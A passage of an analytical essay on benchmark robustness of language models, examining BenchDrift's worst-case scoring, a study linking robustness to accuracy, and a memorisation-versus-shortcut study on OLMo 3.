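| Granite-34B-Code | 1.4 / 48.0 / 88.6 | 5.8 / 46.4 / 89.6 | 0.0 / 19.4 / 66.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 / 48.4 / 91.2 | 14.2 / 54.8 / 92.4 | 0.0 / 9.0 / 46.6 |

Phi-4 has a reported score of 93.4% on GSM8K, but it answered all versions correctly for only 38.2% of the problems. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the worst and best cases averages 74.7 points.

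Qwen3-8B's GSM8K results look wrong, because it scored far below Llama-3.1-8B on that benchmark but well above it on the harder MATH-Hard. Something other than mathematical ability, such as answers being cut off, probably affected them.

### Why more versions lower the worst-case score

Each extra version gives the model another chance to fail. If it gets every original right and has an independent 5% chance of failing each new version, the share of problems on which it fails at least once with *n* versions is

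1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Versions per problem | Problems with at least one failure | Worst-case score | Average-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| 92 | 99% | 1% | 95% |

The model is the same in every row and answers 19 of every 20 versions correctly, but its worst-case score with 20 versions is close to Phi-4's.

Real failures aren't independent, because some problems are fragile and others are not. Thakur and colleagues drew random subsets of the versions and counted the problems whose result changed in either direction. The result changed for about 20% of problems with one version and for 67% with about 13 versions. If every problem were equally likely to change, 13 versions would have changed the result for about 95%. The increase from 20% to 67% still comes entirely from testing more versions.

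Thakur and colleagues don't report average-case scores, although they could calculate them from the same answers. The published figures only set limits on Phi-4's average for GSM8K. Of the problems Phi-4 first got right, it solved all 20 new versions for 41%. An independent 4.4% chance of failing each version would produce that result, and Phi-4 would then be right on about 89% of all versions, even if it never solved a problem that it first got wrong. If it instead failed just one version of each problem it didn't solve every time, the average would be about 91%. If it failed nearly all versions of those problems, the average would be close to the worst-case score of 38.2%. A user who wants to know how often Phi-4 will fail on an ordinary wording needs the average rather than the worst-case score.

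The best-case score has the same defect in the other direction, because guessing inflates it. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random on each of 20 versions would have a 99.7% chance of being right at least once. The best-case scores on MMLU, between 90% and 97%, are therefore weak evidence that the models have knowledge the original wording failed to bring out, which is how Thakur and colleagues interpret such gains.

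FLUKE also counted changes in both directions, but it compared each original with only one new version per test, so its much lower figures for large language models do not contradict these higher ones.

### Are the new versions valid?

The worst-case score is also very sensitive to errors in the recorded answers. If only 2% of the versions that passed the validator had a wrong recorded answer, about a third of problems with 20 versions would contain at least one such version. A perfect model would then have a worst-case score of 67%.

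Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the validator or the judge against human judgement. They reran the experiment with other models in the supporting roles, and the ranking of the targets by fragility hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. But the share of problems that the targets got right at first and then failed in at least one version fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. Thakur and colleagues describe the differences as within their confidence intervals, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way. Most of the fall occurred when Mistral Large replaced the original validator and judge while the generator stayed the same. About a fifth of the measured losses therefore depend on which models serve as validator and judge.

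The most damaging of the 32 changes, dividing a problem into smaller questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into incorrect ones across all the models and benchmarks, but its printed example also raises doubts. The original problem is to add up the given thicknesses of four books. The excerpt from the changed version contains questions such as how much thinner the third book is than the second, but no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the validator was wrong.

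### Entity substitution in BenchDrift

Replacing an entity was among the less harmful changes. Thakur and colleagues give its exact rate only in a graph, but they report that it turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones than retelling the problem for a particular occupation or reordering its paragraphs. The rates for all 32 changes run from 11.7% for added blank space to 48.9% for smaller questions, so the rate for replacing entities is somewhere in the lower part of that range.

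Blank space is a useful comparison because it changes no words. If it turns 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, some of the errors after entity substitution may come from the same general instability rather than from the new names. Thakur and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which should remove most random variation, but they don't report a second run on the unchanged problems.

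Their "entities" are also broader than names. In the published example, the program replaces "the second book" with "the next book". A model's response to that change is weak evidence of how it would handle *Sidhu* in place of *Yang Yang*. As in the graph in *GSM-Symbolic*, though, changing the entities does less harm than many other changes when the answer doesn't depend on who the people are.

### Do better models depend less on wording?

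Thakur and colleagues conclude that the models that score highest on a benchmark depend most on its wording. When the wording changed, strong models lost far more correct answers than they gained, while weak models gained about as many as they lost, or more. The difference between losses and gains had a correlation of 0.98 with the reported score.

Much of this is arithmetic. A model can lose only answers it had right and gain only ones it had wrong. Let *R* be its reported score, *f* the share of right answers that some version breaks, and *g* the share of wrong answers that some version repairs. Then

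losses − gains = *f* × *R* − *g* × (1 − *R*)

If *f* and *g* were the same for every model, this would rise in a straight line with *R*, even though all the models would be equally sensitive to wording. The share *f* is a fairer comparison. On GSM8K it is 59% for Phi-4, 60% for GPT-OSS-20B, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B, 94% for Mistral-7B and 97% for Granite-34B-Code. The stronger models kept more of their correct answers. The pattern is weaker on MMLU but doesn't reverse.

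On this reading, the results are closer to the argument by Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, that models become consistent on a task as they master it. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that combined two wordings of the instructions, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise, and two settings for how freely the model varies its answers. An example counted as robust if the model gave the same answer all 24 times.

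Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On IMDB film reviews, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the examples. Consistency would have been only 33% to 54% if errors had been random, so failures clustered on certain examples, as they did in BenchDrift.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could pay less attention to robustness, because it will improve along with performance. But high accuracy didn't guarantee stability in one of their own experiments or in BenchDrift. In their test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B scored within a point of each other, but the smaller model was consistent on 56% of examples and the larger on 78%. In BenchDrift, GPT-OSS-20B got 94.8% of the original GSM8K problems right, but only 38.0% right in every version.

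The two groups disagree about whether the kind of change matters. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that their changes were interchangeable and had very small effects on accuracy. Thakur and colleagues found a fourfold difference between the most and least harmful changes, and the order was largely the same across their eight models. The results probably differ because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions but, apart from adding noise, left the text of each problem unchanged. Their result therefore doesn't show that a model will be stable when the names or wording of the problem change.

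### Testing exposure directly

None of these experiments established what the models had read. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, were able to check this for OLMo 3, because its developers publish their pretraining data. They used tests of inference between two sentences, such as MNLI. They deleted all the nouns, or shuffled the words, and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

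retained share = 100 × (changed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Without nouns, the seven large language models that answered directly retained 36% to 70% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool earlier models. The researchers searched a slightly earlier version of OLMo's data for exact runs of 13 words, and found matches for the first sentence or passage of about 72% of items in the first part of ANLI and 21% in MNLI. This is evidence against the explanation that the models had memorised more of MNLI, even though MNLI is older and more widely copied.

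They then compared items whose text was in the training data with items whose text was not, for four open models. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and those seven went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four. Having the text in the training data made no visible difference to how well a model handled the changes.

They also wrote new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Volunteers labelled the items, and 368 remained after the researchers removed doubtful ones. Some items imitated MNLI's style, including cues such as the use of words like *not* in contradictions, while others avoided those cues. With nouns removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers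 instead removed *not* and other function words, all seven models they tested retained more on the items without the cues. The models had therefore been using the cues, even on text that was not in their training data.

This doesn't rule out the suspicion that Mirzadeh and colleagues raised about GSM8K. OLMo's data contained much of the source text behind ANLI, but only 10 to 18 matches per task covered a complete test item, including its second sentence. That is too few to show the effect of training a model on a whole question and its answer, which is the exposure that would matter most for a mathematics problem.

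The meaning of "robust" also depends on the test. In BenchDrift, a stable answer is a good sign because the changed problem has the same solution. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis delete the nouns, a person often can't answer, so a model that still answers correctly is probably exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. This weakens the advice of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues to trust models on tasks where they are accurate and consistent. A model that relies on words like *not* would give the same answer under every change that leaves those words in place.
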